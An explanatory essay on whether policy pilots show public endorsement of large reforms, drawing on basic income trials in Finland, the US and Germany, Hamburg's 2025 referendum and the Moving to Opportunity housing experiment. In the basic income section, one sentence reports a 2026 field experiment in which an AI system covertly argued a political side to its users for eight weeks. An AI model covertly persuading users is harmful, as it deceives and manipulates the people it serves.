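# What policy pilots show about whether people would endorse large social changes

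## What a pilot measures and what endorsement means

A policy pilot tests a policy on part of a population, in some places or for a limited time, before anyone decides whether to adopt it. Governments have piloted policies such as wage supplements, grants for staying on at school and treatment orders for drug offenders. Two cases involving basic income, a regular unconditional cash payment, suggest some caution about reading a successful pilot as a sign that the public would want the policy. In Finland, most of the recipients who answered a survey about a two-year trial wanted the payment to become permanent. In Hamburg, 62.7 per cent of those who voted in an October 2025 referendum voted against testing basic income, according to the official results in Statistik Nord's *Volksentscheide und Referenden in Hamburg seit 1998*.

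These results do not contradict each other, because the two groups were answering different questions from different positions. The Finns had received the money, while most Hamburg voters would not have been in the proposed test. It would have paid 2,000 residents for three years, according to osna.fm's *Hamburg Votes for Climate Action, Rejects Basic Income*. Differences of this kind cause most of the difficulty in learning about public support from pilots.

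Jowell (2003), in *Trying It Out*, a review of government pilots for the British Cabinet Office, wanted to reserve the word "pilot" for rigorous early evaluations of a policy that is "still open to adjustment". If ministers have already settled the policy, a pilot is redundant. The most rigorous form is the randomised controlled trial. Researchers draw a sample of people, schools or hospitals, apply the policy to a random half and leave the other half, the control group, as they were. In large enough groups, chance spreads other influences roughly evenly, so a later difference between the halves is reasonable evidence of the policy's effect.

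In a full-scale trial, by contrast, everyone in a city or country lives under the policy for a limited time, which makes the test more realistic but leaves no control group. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), the American psychologist Donald Campbell pointed out that a reform covering everybody at once leaves only the record of earlier years for comparison. Connecticut cracked down on speeding after a record number of road deaths in 1955. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 the next year, and the governor credited the crackdown with saving all 40 lives. Campbell looked at a longer run of years and at four comparable states, and concluded that the crackdown had some effect, but a smaller one than the governor had announced, because part of the drop was the decline that tends to follow an exceptionally bad year.

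Endorsement is a person's judgement that their city or country should adopt or keep a policy. People can endorse a policy without liking how it affects them, such as a tax they hate paying. The timing of the judgement also matters. Prior support is the share of people who favour a policy before they have lived under it, and support after experience is the share who favour keeping it once they have. Hamburg's referendum measured prior support only for testing a policy, not for adopting it.

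### Where the practice comes from

Much of the argument for trying reforms one at a time goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper. In a 1940 lecture, which the blogger leontrolski (2022) reproduces in *Karl Popper on rewrites*, Popper contrasted "piecemeal" social engineering with the Utopian attempt to rebuild society from a blueprint. He argued that nobody has enough experience to predict what a wholesale reconstruction would do, whereas a mistake in a single institution, such as health insurance or the courts, does limited damage and is fairly easy to correct. He also gave a political reason, which bears on endorsement. People agree more readily about existing evils than about an ideal society, because "those who suffer can judge for themselves", so piecemeal reform is more likely to pass democratically.

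Popper took seriously the objection that small experiments are unrealistic. He conceded that an experiment in socialism in an isolated village would be of little value, because we want to know how an institution works under normal social conditions. He proposed altering one institution at a time in the midst of ordinary society, as a government does when it introduces a new kind of tax. A new tax changes the institution for everyone liable to it. A payment to 2,000 people meets only half of Popper's condition. It takes place in normal society, but the tax system, the labour market and everyone else's expectations stay much as they were.

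Alexander (2024), in *The Open Society as an Enemy*, raises the opposite objection, that changing one institution at a time is too little. Alexander accepts that nobody knows enough to rebuild a whole society, but thinks Popper left out a middle option, in which reformers redesign a set of linked problems together. The argument uses an image from evolutionary biology, a landscape where each point is a possible combination of policies and height is how well the society does. A reformer who changes one policy at a time and keeps only improvements will climb the nearest hill and stop there, even if there is a higher one across a valley. This matters for pilots because voters might reject each part of a package separately and still want to keep the whole, or the reverse, and a test of one part would not reveal it.

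In a 1969 paper, Campbell called on modern nations to try out new programmes, find out whether they worked, and keep, copy, change or drop them accordingly. He thought politics was the main obstacle, because officials who have promised that a reform will succeed cannot risk an honest test of it. He wanted them to campaign on the seriousness of the problem instead, and to have a second policy ready in case the first failed. As a compromise with lobbying, he suggested letting the usual political pressures decide which areas were eligible for a pilot, then holding a public lottery between matched pairs. In a later essay, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Experimenting Society*, he asked whether Popper's open society could also be an experimenting one.

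Jowell's review team collected information on 123 past and planned pilots across nine British government departments. Jowell sorted them into impact pilots, which test what a policy does, and process pilots, which test how best to deliver it, but noted that many try to do both. Neither type is designed to measure whether the public endorses the policy.

### Four things that are easy to run together

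Someone who says that a pilot "worked" and that people "supported" it may mean that participants did better, that they liked the policy, that they would vote for it, or that the whole electorate would keep it after living under it. Evidence for one of these claims can be weak evidence for the next.

Participants' satisfaction with a programme is different from its effect on them. From 1997 Britain's New Deal for Lone Parents offered lone parents on benefits a personal adviser to help them towards work, starting in eight areas. Jowell reports that two out of three participants said they had benefited. Yet the evaluators estimated that about 80 per cent of the jobs participants went on to get would have come about without the programme. Both findings can be right. A parent who would have found a job anyway may still have been glad of the advice, and probably could not have known what would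 have happened without it, so satisfaction with the programme and its effect on employment are poor guides to each other.

How much someone likes a policy also doesn't determine whether they would vote for it. The Connecticut crackdown was unpopular, by Campbell's account, but a driver who resented it could still have thought the state should continue it. A recipient of a cash benefit can enjoy the money and still think the country cannot afford to pay it to everyone.

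The largest step is inferring how the electorate would vote from how participants vote. The electorate includes people who took no part in the pilot but would pay for the policy, host it or feel its effects at full scale. It is hard to predict even whether they would react for or against it. When the British government piloted an allowance for teenagers from poorer families who stayed in education, MPs from neighbouring constituencies pressed hard to have it in their areas too. A pilot can also change the opinions of people who never took part. Jowell credits a small trial of information packs for home sellers, covering 159 existing homes and 30 new ones, with winning over some of the policy's opponents, though they had only seen evidence from the trial and had not lived with the rule.

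### The gap as a sum of differences

It helps to write the distance between the first kind of support and the last as a sum. Let P be the share of a pilot's participants who want the policy adopted, and E the share of the whole electorate who would want to keep it after living under it. Then:

E = P + who + where + scale + time + experience

Each term is the change in support, in percentage points, from altering one condition of the pilot while holding fixed the conditions already altered:

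- **Who** replaces the participants with a cross-section of adults in the same places, including those who refused to join and those who would pay without receiving.
- **Where** moves the test from the pilot sites to places typical of the country. The choice of sites can matter a good deal. Britain picked the test areas for Earnings Top-Up, a wage supplement for low-paid workers without children, because it was likely to have most impact there.
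- **Scale** extends the policy to everyone it is meant for, so that taxes, prices, staffing and behaviour adjust.
- **Time** removes the end date, so that people can plan around the policy and its slower effects have room to appear.
- **Experience** is the change in opinion that comes from living under the policy for years. It may include learning, a preference for whatever is already in place (status quo bias) and a shift in what people want (adaptation).

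Suppose a pilot of a cash benefit ends with 70 per cent of participants in favour. All the figures below are invented.

| Term | Reason in this example | Change (points) | Support (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Starting point | Participants at the end of the pilot | | 70 |
| Who | Taxpayers who receive nothing now count | −18 | 52 |
| Where | The pilot towns had unusually high unemployment | −4 | 48 |
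| Scale | Taxes rise to pay for the benefit | −8 | 40 |
| Time | People can rely on a permanent payment | +3 | 43 |
| Experience | The harms that opponents feared do not appear | +9 | 52 |

The policy ends with a narrow majority, below the 70 per cent support in the pilot. If experience had raised support by only 5 points, the policy would have ended with 48 per cent and lost.

A bigger pilot would barely reduce the uncertainty in this example. With 2,000 respondents, ordinary sampling error on the 70 per cent is about 2 points either way. Suppose, generously, that researchers knew each of the five terms to within 4 points, with independent errors. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the margin on the final figure is about 9 points, and support could plausibly lie between 43 and 61 per cent. Ten times as many respondents would cut the sampling error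 to 0.6 points but leave the final margin at about 9. The margin would be wider if the errors were all in the same direction, as they might be when the same enthusiasts chose the sites and recruited the volunteers.

The equation is true by definition, since each term is whatever change occurs at that step. It can't be used to predict anything until someone estimates the terms. Their sizes also depend on the order of the steps, because the conditions interact. For example, a tax rise that barely affects endorsement in a rich city may determine it in a poor one. So "the scale effect" is not a fixed number that one could measure in one country and subtract in another.

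The sum draws on Campbell's list of threats to external validity, which are reasons a result may not carry over to other settings. Campbell warned that the people in a test may respond differently from everyone else, and that the test may be artificial in ways that regular use of the policy would not be. These warnings cover who takes part and, more loosely, place, scale and duration. But they are about whether an effect generalises. Endorsement is a judgement, and people can change their minds, so the sum needs a separate term for experience.

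### Why pilots put outcomes first

Most pilots were not designed to estimate E. Departments commission them to find out whether a policy changes behaviour, and at what cost. Some pilots in Jowell's survey also covered beneficiaries' perceptions, and others covered general public opinion, but these were optional additions. When a policy comes from a manifesto, ministers may also feel that the public has already approved it.

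Outcomes such as employment are also easier to measure well. Kela's *Basic income experiment* explains that the Finnish evaluators took employment from official registers and relied on a survey for wellbeing. Registers include people who would never return a questionnaire, and they cover the control group in the same way as the recipients. *Removing Welfare Traps* reports a slight first-year gain in employment of 1.5 days a year, against an average of 49 days in the control group, with a margin of error that includes zero. In a survey, response rates can differ between groups. Campbell gave the example of a fellowship office that writes to past applicants and hears back mainly from the winners. Campbell thought it would be better to use an independent agency and accept an equally low response from winners and losers.

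Recipients' praise can also be misleading. "Human courtesy and gratitude being what it is," Campbell wrote, voluntary testimonials are the surest way to a favourable evaluation. Praise is likely to be warmer when recipients give their names, when they answer directly to the people running the programme, when those people will still have influence over them afterwards, and when the questions are about feelings rather than checkable facts. Randomisation does not remove this bias, because social programmes seldom have a placebo and recipients know they have had the benefit.

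An evaluator can measure endorsement somewhat better by having an independent body anonymously ask both recipients and the control group whether the country should adopt the policy for everyone. In a randomised trial with similar response rates, the difference between the groups' answers estimates how receiving the benefit changed support for the policy, including any effect of gratitude. The control group's answers are also useful on their own because they come from people who were eligible but did not receive the benefit. But both groups come from the population selected for the pilot, and neither has paid the taxes or experienced the labour market that the full policy would bring.

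## What basic income trials did to support for basic income

In separate trials, researchers in Finland, the United States and Germany gave some people a regular unconditional income, then compared their political views with those of people who received little or nothing. The comparison should show whether receiving a basic income makes people support the policy more. Finnish recipients supported it more than the control group did, while the American and German researchers found little change in political views.

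### Finland

In 2017 and 2018, the Finnish state paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month in place of their usual unemployment benefit. They did not have to look for work to get it, and they kept it if they found a job. During the trial, interviewers asked recipients and a control group the same questions. Simanainen and Kangas (2020), in *Speaking to those who know it best*, found significantly more support for basic income among recipients than in the control group.

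Recipients were also better able to give any opinion on basic income. "Significantly" here means only that chance alone would seldom produce such a difference, so the effect on support may have been small.

*The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, the plan for a later American trial, notes that survey response rates in Finland were low. This weakens the survey evidence, because randomisation makes the two whole groups alike, but the people in each who agree to an interview may still differ.

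Differences in who agreed to be interviewed could quite easily produce a false effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that the payment changed nobody's mind and 70 per cent of each group favoured basic income. If 30 per cent of the supporters among the recipients gave an interview but only 15 per cent of the opponents did, 82 per cent of the interviewed recipients would be in favour. This example needs a fairly large difference in willingness to talk, and one that is missing from the control group, but people who are pleased with a payment may well be more willing to talk to a researcher about it.

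### The United States

The American trial grew out of an argument for testing basic income before adopting it. According to Corinth and Mayhew (2026), Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, suggested that technology might displace so many workers that the country would need a universal basic income. He argued in 2016 that someone should pilot the idea first, and later helped fund one of the largest pilots.

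OpenResearch, a non-profit research organisation, designed that pilot. Non-profits gave 1,000 low-income adults in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month, tax-free, for three years. They gave a control group of 2,000 others $50 a month to keep them answering surveys. The larger payments added $12,000 a year to household incomes that averaged a little under $30,000. David Broockman, the political scientist on the team, said on the podcast Why Is This Happening? that the two groups dropped out at fairly similar rates. The American evidence is better than the Finnish in this respect.

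*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports that the money had no effect on voting, other political engagement, trust in government or support for democracy, and that political preferences largely did not change. The estimates were precise enough to rule out extra income alone as the reason richer Americans tend to be more conservative on economic questions.

The trial is stronger evidence about economic views in general than about support for basic income. The researchers' plan for the study, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, included asking participants whether they agreed that the government should provide every American with a universal basic income, but it grouped this question with others about redistribution, taxes and public services. Broockman said that views on government transfer programmes did not move on average. An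 average can hide movement on a single question, and there was some evidence that this one did, because recipients became slightly more favourable to work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

Recipients shifted towards supporting work requirements even though they had just spent three years receiving money without any, so the experience did not persuade them that public benefits should be unconditional. Broockman suggested two possible reasons. Recipients may have wanted to show the researchers that they would not abuse a payment, or they may have credited their own effort for what they achieved with the money and concluded that work was what mattered.

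The team also interviewed 156 participants about every six months. Elizabeth Rhodes, who directed the research, said on the podcast that nobody described the money as bad for them, but recipients disagreed about whether everyone should get it. Some thought it had reached them at the right moment and would have done less good five years earlier. Others named someone they knew who would misuse it. Some liked how smoothly the payments arrived but doubted that a government would run them so simply. When asked which policies would help most, participants ranked cash below cheaper healthcare, education and housing.

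In a satisfaction survey, nearly all of the same people would have expressed approval, but their answers would have poorly predicted how they would vote.

### Germany

Nearly 200,000 private donors funded the Basic Income Pilot Project in Germany. The organisers' summary, *Unexpected effects*, reports no significant change in participants' political attitudes. It gives no margin of error, so the money may have had no effect, or an effect too small for the study to detect. The organisers add that attitudes might take longer to change, and that a basic income from the state might have a different effect from one funded by donors.

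### Did it matter who paid?

The German organisers' second suggestion is the most popular explanation for the difference between the trials. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* from the American trial argues that when government transfers change people's politics, it is probably because people credit or blame the government for what has happened to them, not because they have extra income. Participants in the American trial knew that the government had nothing to do with their money.

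Broockman pointed to some independent support for this in a study by the political scientist Brian Hamel of two American job-creation programmes from the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration hired people directly, and support for the Democrats, who had created it, rose. The Public Works Administration subsidised jobs in private firms, where the government's part was harder to see, and Hamel found no such effect. The trials' results on trust fit the same pattern, as Finnish recipients came to trust state institutions more, while the Americans' trust in government did not change.

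But Hamel's study concerns votes for Democrats, and someone can vote for the party that gave them a job without thinking the state should employ everyone. The theory explains the Finnish result only if people also go from thinking "the state helped me" to thinking "the state should do this for everybody".

The American interviews suggest what that step might be. Several recipients doubted that a government could deliver cash without errors, fraud and endless paperwork. Finnish recipients had seen their government do it every month for two years. They may have become more supportive because this eased a practical doubt, and less out of gratitude. If so, part of the Finnish effect came from learning that the scheme could work, and people who merely heard that it ran smoothly might become more supportive too. Nobody has tested this directly.

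Other differences could produce the same pattern. The low response rate in Finland might account for some or all of the gap, as the calculation above shows, and could also have inflated the increase in trust. The participants' circumstances were also quite different. Every Finnish recipient was unemployed at the start and dealing with the benefits system. OpenResearch recruited people aged 21 to 40 with household incomes up to three times the poverty line. It left out anyone who received disability benefits or a housing subsidy, because the payments might have made them lose help that is hard to get back. So the American sample excluded many of the people who relied most on the existing system.

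Another difference is that most Americans in the trial received $1,000 a month on top of what they already had, while the Finnish payment replaced a benefit. For many Finnish recipients, the main change was that the conditions disappeared. Their experience was closer to a reform of social security, and they could compare it with the system it would replace. American recipients learned what it was like to have more money, which is less informative about whether a government should reorganise its benefits.

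Finland also changed its unemployment rules halfway through the trial. Claimants now had to prove they were looking for work, which affected the control group more than the recipients. It is unclear which way this moved the result. Recipients may have valued basic income more because it spared them the new rules. But the control group may have become more supportive of basic income for the same reason, which would have narrowed the gap in support between the groups.

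Another possibility is that opinions about basic income are hard to change. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which an AI system covertly argued a side to its users. Researchers asked the users each week about universal basic income, in almost the same words that OpenResearch had used. The experiment involved no payments, and the persuasion had little effect. Being argued with is different from being paid, but if neither changes opinions much, the Finnish result needs a special explanation and the American one doesn't.

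The puzzle may also be smaller than it looks. The low response rate could have exaggerated the Finnish effect, and averaging the answers to many questions could easily hide a modest change on one of them. Who made the payments is a reasonable explanation but not an established one, since it rests on one public trial and two private ones that differed in many other ways. A convincing test would give everyone in the trial identical payments and randomly assign whether the state or a charity sent them.

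### The missing tax

No one paid more tax to fund the payments in any of the three trials, which matters even for the recipients' own opinions. OpenResearch noted in its plan that the payment was untaxed and so gave recipients no new financial reason to care about tax rates. It cited a study in which lottery winners changed their views on the estate tax, which they now had reason to worry about, but hardly changed their views on other economic questions. People seem to revise their views on the particular tax that affects them, and the trials included no such tax.

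Opinion in Finland may also depend on the tax. The title of a 2016 research post by Airio and colleagues, published by Finland's Social Insurance Institution and cited by Simanainen and Kangas, reports reservations about basic income models based on a flat tax. Once a proposal names an amount and a tax rate, people can work out whether they would gain from it. The table shows what someone would have left each month under two invented schemes, assuming, for simplicity, that the flat rate applies to all earnings and no other taxes or benefits matter.

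| Invented scheme | Left from earnings of €1,000 | Left from earnings of €3,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| €500 a month, 40% flat tax | €1,100 | €2,300 |
| €800 a month, 55% flat tax | €1,250 | €2,150 |

A basic income of €800 a month with a 55 per cent tax would leave anyone earning less than €2,000 a month better off than one of €500 with a 40 per cent tax, and anyone earning more worse off. Two people who both like the general idea of a basic income could therefore disagree about either version.

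People's views may not follow these sums exactly. Some may object to a rate of 55 per cent without working out what they would receive in return. Others may worry that it would make other people less willing to work.

Respondents to an opinion survey that names a tax rate know the rate but have no experience of the policy. The trials had the opposite weakness, because recipients experienced the policy without the tax.

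### Can an experiment include the tax?

Karl Widerquist, a philosopher and prominent supporter of basic income, argues in *The Devil's in the Caveats* that testing a universal basic income in a rich country is practically impossible. He reasons that the policy consists of a payment and the taxes that fund it, and that the difference between them is what matters to each person. Under a hypothetical scheme that pays €500 a month and taxes earnings at 40 per cent, someone earning €1,000 a month would receive €500 and pay €400, a net gain of €100. An experiment that gave this person €500 without the tax would exaggerate the gain fivefold. Someone earning more than €1,250 a month would pay more under the scheme than they received.

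Researchers cannot levy taxes, so they have three options. They can restrict the trial to people too poor to pay much tax under the real policy. Widerquist thinks this worked for trials in very poor villages in Namibia and India, but few people in a rich country would qualify. They can ignore the tax, which makes the results nearly useless as a forecast. Or they can reduce the payment as the recipient's income rises, which turns it into a negative income tax, which American and Canadian governments tested in the 1970s.

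A negative income tax can leave people with the same disposable income as a universal payment with a matching tax rate, so Widerquist accepts it as a fair approximation. Researchers still have to assume that people react to a payment that shrinks as their earnings rise the same way they would react to a fixed payment and a larger tax bill. That assumption may not hold for endorsement. If voters react to the tax rate itself, a scheme that hides the rate inside a shrinking payment would probably be more popular than one that shows it on a payslip.

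The approximation also fails completely for people who would lose money. Nobody would volunteer for an experiment that substantially cut their income, and forcing people to take part would raise serious ethical and legal problems. Widerquist concludes that a trial can examine at best half of the policy's effects. He was writing mainly about effects on work and welfare, but his argument applies at least as strongly to public support, because the people a trial must leave out have the clearest reason to vote against basic income.

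Widerquist also argues that better evidence would not necessarily produce agreement. In the 1970s trials, some recipients took longer to find their next job, and many commentators treated any reduction in work as a failure. Widerquist replies that people who can afford to wait may find better jobs, and that it is not obviously good for workers to be desperate. Two voters could accept the same finding and draw opposite conclusions, so accurately predicting the effects of basic income would not be enough to predict whether people would want it.

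The trials still have value, and Widerquist wants researchers to present their results as one part of a larger body of evidence. Landry (2024), in a report for the Jain Family Institute, an American research organisation, similarly accepts that pilots cannot give a simple yes or no on basic income, but thinks they provide valuable evidence about large temporary cash payments. Landry thinks this evidence goes against enthusiasts as well as critics. For example, there is little sign that the cash led recipients to start valuable businesses or return to education.

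Trials can also settle some narrower questions about endorsement. They can show whether receiving the money changes recipients' minds, and the American result suggests that it usually doesn't change them much. They can reveal recipients' objections too, which are more informative than their support. Recipients get the money without paying towards it, so they ought to be among the easiest people to win over, and their support is weak evidence of what taxpayers think. If a majority of recipients opposed making the policy universal, it would be hard to believe that the wider electorate would endorse it.

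More trials do not seem to have won over the public. The Jain Family Institute (2022) counted more than 60 guaranteed income pilots across the United States in about two years, yet found that polling still showed a widespread belief that public benefits should depend on work.

### What voters decided

A public vote does include the people who would pay. The closest case to a vote on a pilot is Hamburg's referendum of October 2025, in which 37.3 per cent voted for the proposed trial. Radio Hamburg's *Verfassungsgericht entscheidet über Wiederholung von Volksentscheid* reports that a representative group of 2,000 residents would have received €1,346 a month plus health insurance, at 2025 rates, with their own income deducted. The plan was therefore close to the negative income tax that Widerquist expects researchers to fall back on. Better-off participants would have received little or nothing,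 but nobody in the experiment would have paid a new tax.

Hamburg voters passed a climate measure the same day, with 53.2 per cent in favour, so an unusually conservative turnout does not fully explain the result. *Endgültige Ergebnisse der Volksentscheide "Hamburg testet Grundeinkommen" und "Hamburger Zukunftsentscheid"* (Statistikamt Nord, 2025) shows that turnout in the two votes differed by only 55 people out of some 573,000. The climate measure received 304,063 yes votes and the basic income trial 212,680, so at least 91,000 people supported the climate measure but not the trial. Hamburg also requires yes votes from a fifth of the electorate, and the trial fell about 50,000 short.

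The no votes are harder to interpret. Some voters presumably opposed basic income. Others may have objected to spending public money on an experiment, or to this trial's design. A supporter of basic income could also have voted no if Widerquist had convinced them that the trial would not answer the important questions.

The campaigners asked Hamburg's constitutional court to order a new vote, arguing that the authorities had sent out the voting papers too early, that members of the government had broken their duty of neutrality, and that the governing Social Democrats and Greens had made false claims in the statement enclosed with the papers. The court refused on 2 October 2026. According to Radio Hamburg's *Volksentscheid zum Grundeinkommen wird nicht wiederholt*, the judges found that the governing parties had partly breached their duty to be objective, but not seriously enough to justify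 a rerun. The no side won by nearly 145,000 votes, so about one in five no voters would have had to switch sides for the basic income trial to win a majority.

Voters in Hamburg were deciding only whether to test a basic income. Switzerland held a national referendum on basic income itself in 2016, as *Universal Basic Income* (2019) notes, and voters rejected it. Neither electorate had lived under a basic income, so these votes measure support beforehand, not what people would think after some years of receiving the payment and paying the tax.

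## Who takes part: volunteers, refusers and neighbours in Moving to Opportunity

The Hamburg referendum let people outside the proposed trial vote on it, and most of those who voted rejected the trial. Pilots seldom leave good records of people who don't take part. Moving to Opportunity, an American housing experiment that began in 1994, is a partial exception. Its records show how the families who applied differed from neighbours who did not, and how many of the families who won a voucher used it. In one of the five cities, people living where the families might move publicly opposed the programme.

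The idea for Moving to Opportunity came from a court case over segregation in Chicago's public housing. Under the settlement, the Gautreaux programme helped poor black families to move, and those who went to the suburbs later did better at work and in education than those who moved within the city. But Gautreaux was not an experiment, and nobody collected data on the families who failed to rent a home, as Shroder (2001) points out in *Moving to Opportunity*. Congress authorised a proper test in 1992.

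The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) enrolled 4,604 families between 1994 and 1998 in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York, according to HUD's *The Moving to Opportunity for Fair Housing Demonstration Program Final Impacts Evaluation*. All had children and lived in public or other subsidised housing in very poor areas. A lottery put each family in one of three groups:

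- **Restricted voucher:** a rent subsidy that the family could use only in an area with a poverty rate below 10 per cent, plus help from a counsellor in finding a home. After a year the family could move anywhere.
- **Ordinary voucher:** the same subsidy with no limit on where to live and no special counselling.
- **Control group:** no voucher from the programme, but the family could stay in its subsidised housing.

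Families with a voucher paid 30 per cent of their income towards rent and utilities, and the subsidy covered the rest up to a local limit. They had four to six months to find a home.

### The families who applied

Shroder, an economist at HUD, reports a comparison of 2,414 applicants with 6,813 other families in the same public housing projects. It covers every city except Chicago, where the data were too poor.

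| | Applied | Did not apply |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average age of head of household | 35 | 41 |
| Receiving cash welfare | 75% | 51% |
| Employed | 22% | 30% |
| Average family income | $9,365 | $10,769 |

The applicants were younger and poorer, and many were frightened. More than three-quarters said getting away from drugs and gangs was their first or second reason for applying. Among early applicants, a quarter said someone had threatened a family member with a knife or gun in the previous six months.

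Even families that did not want to live in a richer area had a good reason to apply, which was to get a voucher sooner. Most cities had very long waiting lists for vouchers, and the lottery let families in public housing bypass them, as Comey, Popkin and Franks (2012) explain. Applicants could not know in advance which kind of voucher they would get.

About 26 in every 100 families in Shroder's comparison applied. If families in these projects won and used restricted vouchers at the same rates as in the experiment as a whole, about 10 of the 100 won one and 5 moved with it. The programme's supporters usually have the experience of those 5 families in mind.

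### The effect of an offer and the effect of a move

Kling, Liebman and Katz (2007) found in *Experimental Analysis of Neighborhood Effects* that only 47 per cent of the families who won a restricted voucher used it. Families who used the voucher were more likely than those who didn't to have found their neighbourhood very unsafe at night and to have expected to find a new flat. They might have fared differently from the control group even without a voucher, so comparing the two groups directly would be a mistake.

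The safe comparison is between everyone who won a voucher, whether or not they used it, and everyone in the control group. The difference is the effect of being offered a voucher. Researchers can then work out the effect of using one:

effect of use = effect of offer ÷ take-up

For example, about five years after the lottery, the adult obesity rate was 4.8 percentage points lower in the restricted-voucher group than in the control group. Of every 100 adults offered this voucher, 53 didn't use it. If it had no effect on them, the whole reduction must have occurred among the 47 who did use it, which means a reduction of about 10 percentage points for that group (4.8 divided by 47). Kling and colleagues, using a statistically adjusted take-up rate, estimate 10.3 points.

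This calculation assumes that the offer had no effect on families who did not move. Kling and colleagues call that a reasonable approximation but not strictly true, since a family might have gained something from meeting a counsellor or lost something by searching unsuccessfully for a home. They also assume that losing the lottery did not itself affect the control group. Some families in that group later got vouchers from other sources, so the estimate compares moving through the programme with whatever the family would otherwise have done, which sometimes included moving.

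An official who wants to repeat the offer to similar applicants needs to know the effect of the offer, because some applicants will not use it. A family deciding whether to move would be more interested in the effect of using it. Neither figure applies to the families who never applied for the programme. They might have gained less because they had less violence to escape, or they might have gained more but never heard about the programme.

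Chyn (2018), in *Moved to Opportunity*, studied families who were forced to leave public housing when it was demolished. The results suggest that children can gain from a better neighbourhood even when their families did not choose to move. That makes it more likely that the children of families who did not apply to Moving to Opportunity would have benefited too, although their parents might still have resented having to go.

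### Benefits that appeared after twenty years

Kling and colleagues analysed a survey from 2002, an average of five years after the lottery. They found that adults offered vouchers lived in safer neighbourhoods and had better mental health than the control group. In the control group, 46.6 per cent said they felt calm and peaceful, compared with 6 points more among adults offered the restricted voucher. That implies an increase of about 13 points for those who moved. Obesity fell, but there was no significant effect on physical health overall.

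The vouchers had no effect on earnings either. The share of adults with a job rose from under 25 per cent in early 1995 to over 50 per cent in 2001, but it rose about equally in all three groups. Without a control group, an official could have wrongly credited the vouchers with doubling employment.

Teenage girls did better, while teenage boys did worse. The offer of a restricted voucher cut the share of girls who had used marijuana in the past month by 6.5 points, from 13.1 per cent in the control group, but raised the share of boys who had smoked by 10.3 points, from 12.5 per cent. Researchers are still trying to understand such differences. *Indirect effect, through aspects of neighborhood affluence and racial/ethnic composition* (2026) looks at whether the make-up of the new neighbourhoods helps explain the vouchers' effect on psychiatric disorders in boys and girls.

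HUD describes the earlier results as disappointing to many researchers and policymakers. Its final evaluation, 10 to 15 years after families enrolled, found further gains in adults' health. Blood tests detected diabetes in 20.4 per cent of the control group, and the rate was 5.2 points lower among adults offered the restricted voucher. But the evaluation still found no sign of higher earnings, for the adults or for the children who had grown up by then.

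Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016) found different results in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* when they linked the families to tax records up to 2012 and separated the children by age. Children under 13 at the time of the lottery earned $1,624 a year more in their mid-twenties if their family had won a restricted voucher. For those whose families used it, the gain was $3,477, or 31 per cent of the control group's average income of $11,270. They were also more likely to go to college.

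Children who were 13 to 18 at the lottery gained nothing measurable. Their income was an estimated $967 lower if their family won the restricted voucher, though a difference that size could easily be due to chance. Chetty and colleagues suggest that moving disrupts a child's life, and that only younger children stay in the new neighbourhood long enough to make up for it. The experiment cannot prove this, because the children who moved youngest also stayed longest.

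Researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will eventually find a group that seems to have benefited. Chetty and colleagues guarded against this well. They expected larger gains for younger children before they looked at the results, based on data from more than five million other families who had moved, and their result held up in a test that accounted for the many subgroups earlier researchers had examined.

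An evaluation after five or even ten years would have missed what now looks like the programme's main benefit. A child who was eight in 1996 was 14 at the 2002 survey and 24 in the last year of the tax data. Waiting alone may not have been enough, since earlier researchers had not grouped the children by their age when they moved. Chetty and colleagues also found no effect when they used only the data up to 2008 and ignored age.

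This delay affects endorsement as well as evaluation. A mother asked in 2002 whether the programme was worth keeping could have described quieter nights and safer streets, but she could not have known what her eight-year-old would later earn. Taxpayers in the 1990s also had no evidence of the later gains in tax revenue. Chetty and colleagues estimate that the children who moved young paid an extra $394 a year in federal income tax in their mid-twenties, and that if such gains last, they will cover the extra cost of the restricted voucher compared with public housing.

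### What using a voucher shows about support

Fewer than half of the families offered the restricted voucher used it. The rest included both families who decided to stay and families who looked for a flat and could not find one, so the take-up rate does not measure how many families wanted what the programme offered.

Differences between cities suggest that the difficulty of finding a flat was a large part of why families did not use their vouchers. Shroder reports that 61 per cent of families used the restricted voucher in Los Angeles but only 34 per cent in Chicago. Families in Los Angeles may have been somewhat keener to leave, but Kling and colleagues note that the cities also differed in how much help counsellors gave and in how hard it was to rent a home. Many applicants had bad credit, which put landlords off.

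In a later experiment that tested the effect of help directly, *Creating Moves to Opportunity*, Bergman, Chetty and colleagues (2024) gave some families with housing vouchers information, money and personal help with their search. Of these families, 53 per cent moved to areas where poor children tend to do well, compared with 15 per cent of those who did not get the help. A second trial showed that most of the increase came from the personal help. In an earlier version of the paper (2019), they reported that the families who got help tended to stay in their new areas and were more satisfied with them. They concluded that many poor families have no strong preference for the areas where they usually end up.

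The assistance mostly helped families to do something that many were already willing to do, so the 38-point increase in moves to such areas should not be read as an equal increase in support for living there. Low take-up in Moving to Opportunity is therefore weak evidence that families rejected the idea. High take-up in the later experiment does not show that families endorsed it either, because people can accept practical help from a friendly adviser without expressing any view on housing policy.

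Take-up was also a poor guide to which voucher did more good. Among families with children under 13, 66 per cent used the ordinary voucher and 48 per cent the restricted one. But moving with an ordinary voucher raised the children's later income by $1,723, about half as much as moving with a restricted one. Even averaged over all the families who received an offer, including those who stayed, the gain was larger for the restricted voucher, at $1,624 compared with roughly $1,100 for the ordinary one.

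Some families left their new neighbourhoods after the first year, which might look like a change of mind. HUD's figures give the average poverty rate where families lived:

| | At the start | First move | After 4–7 years | After 10–15 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Moved with restricted voucher | 53% | 11% | 19% | 21% |
| Control group | 53% | – | 40% | 31% |

The movers did drift towards poorer areas, but probably few returned to places like those they had left. In Boston, none of those who had moved with a restricted voucher was living in a high-poverty area one to three years after the lottery. The Abell Foundation (2022) reports that families in a later Baltimore programme, set up after a court case, were also mostly still in less poor areas seven years after they received their vouchers. The figures don't show whether those who moved on disliked the area or left for another reason,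 such as a rent increase or the landlord selling the building.

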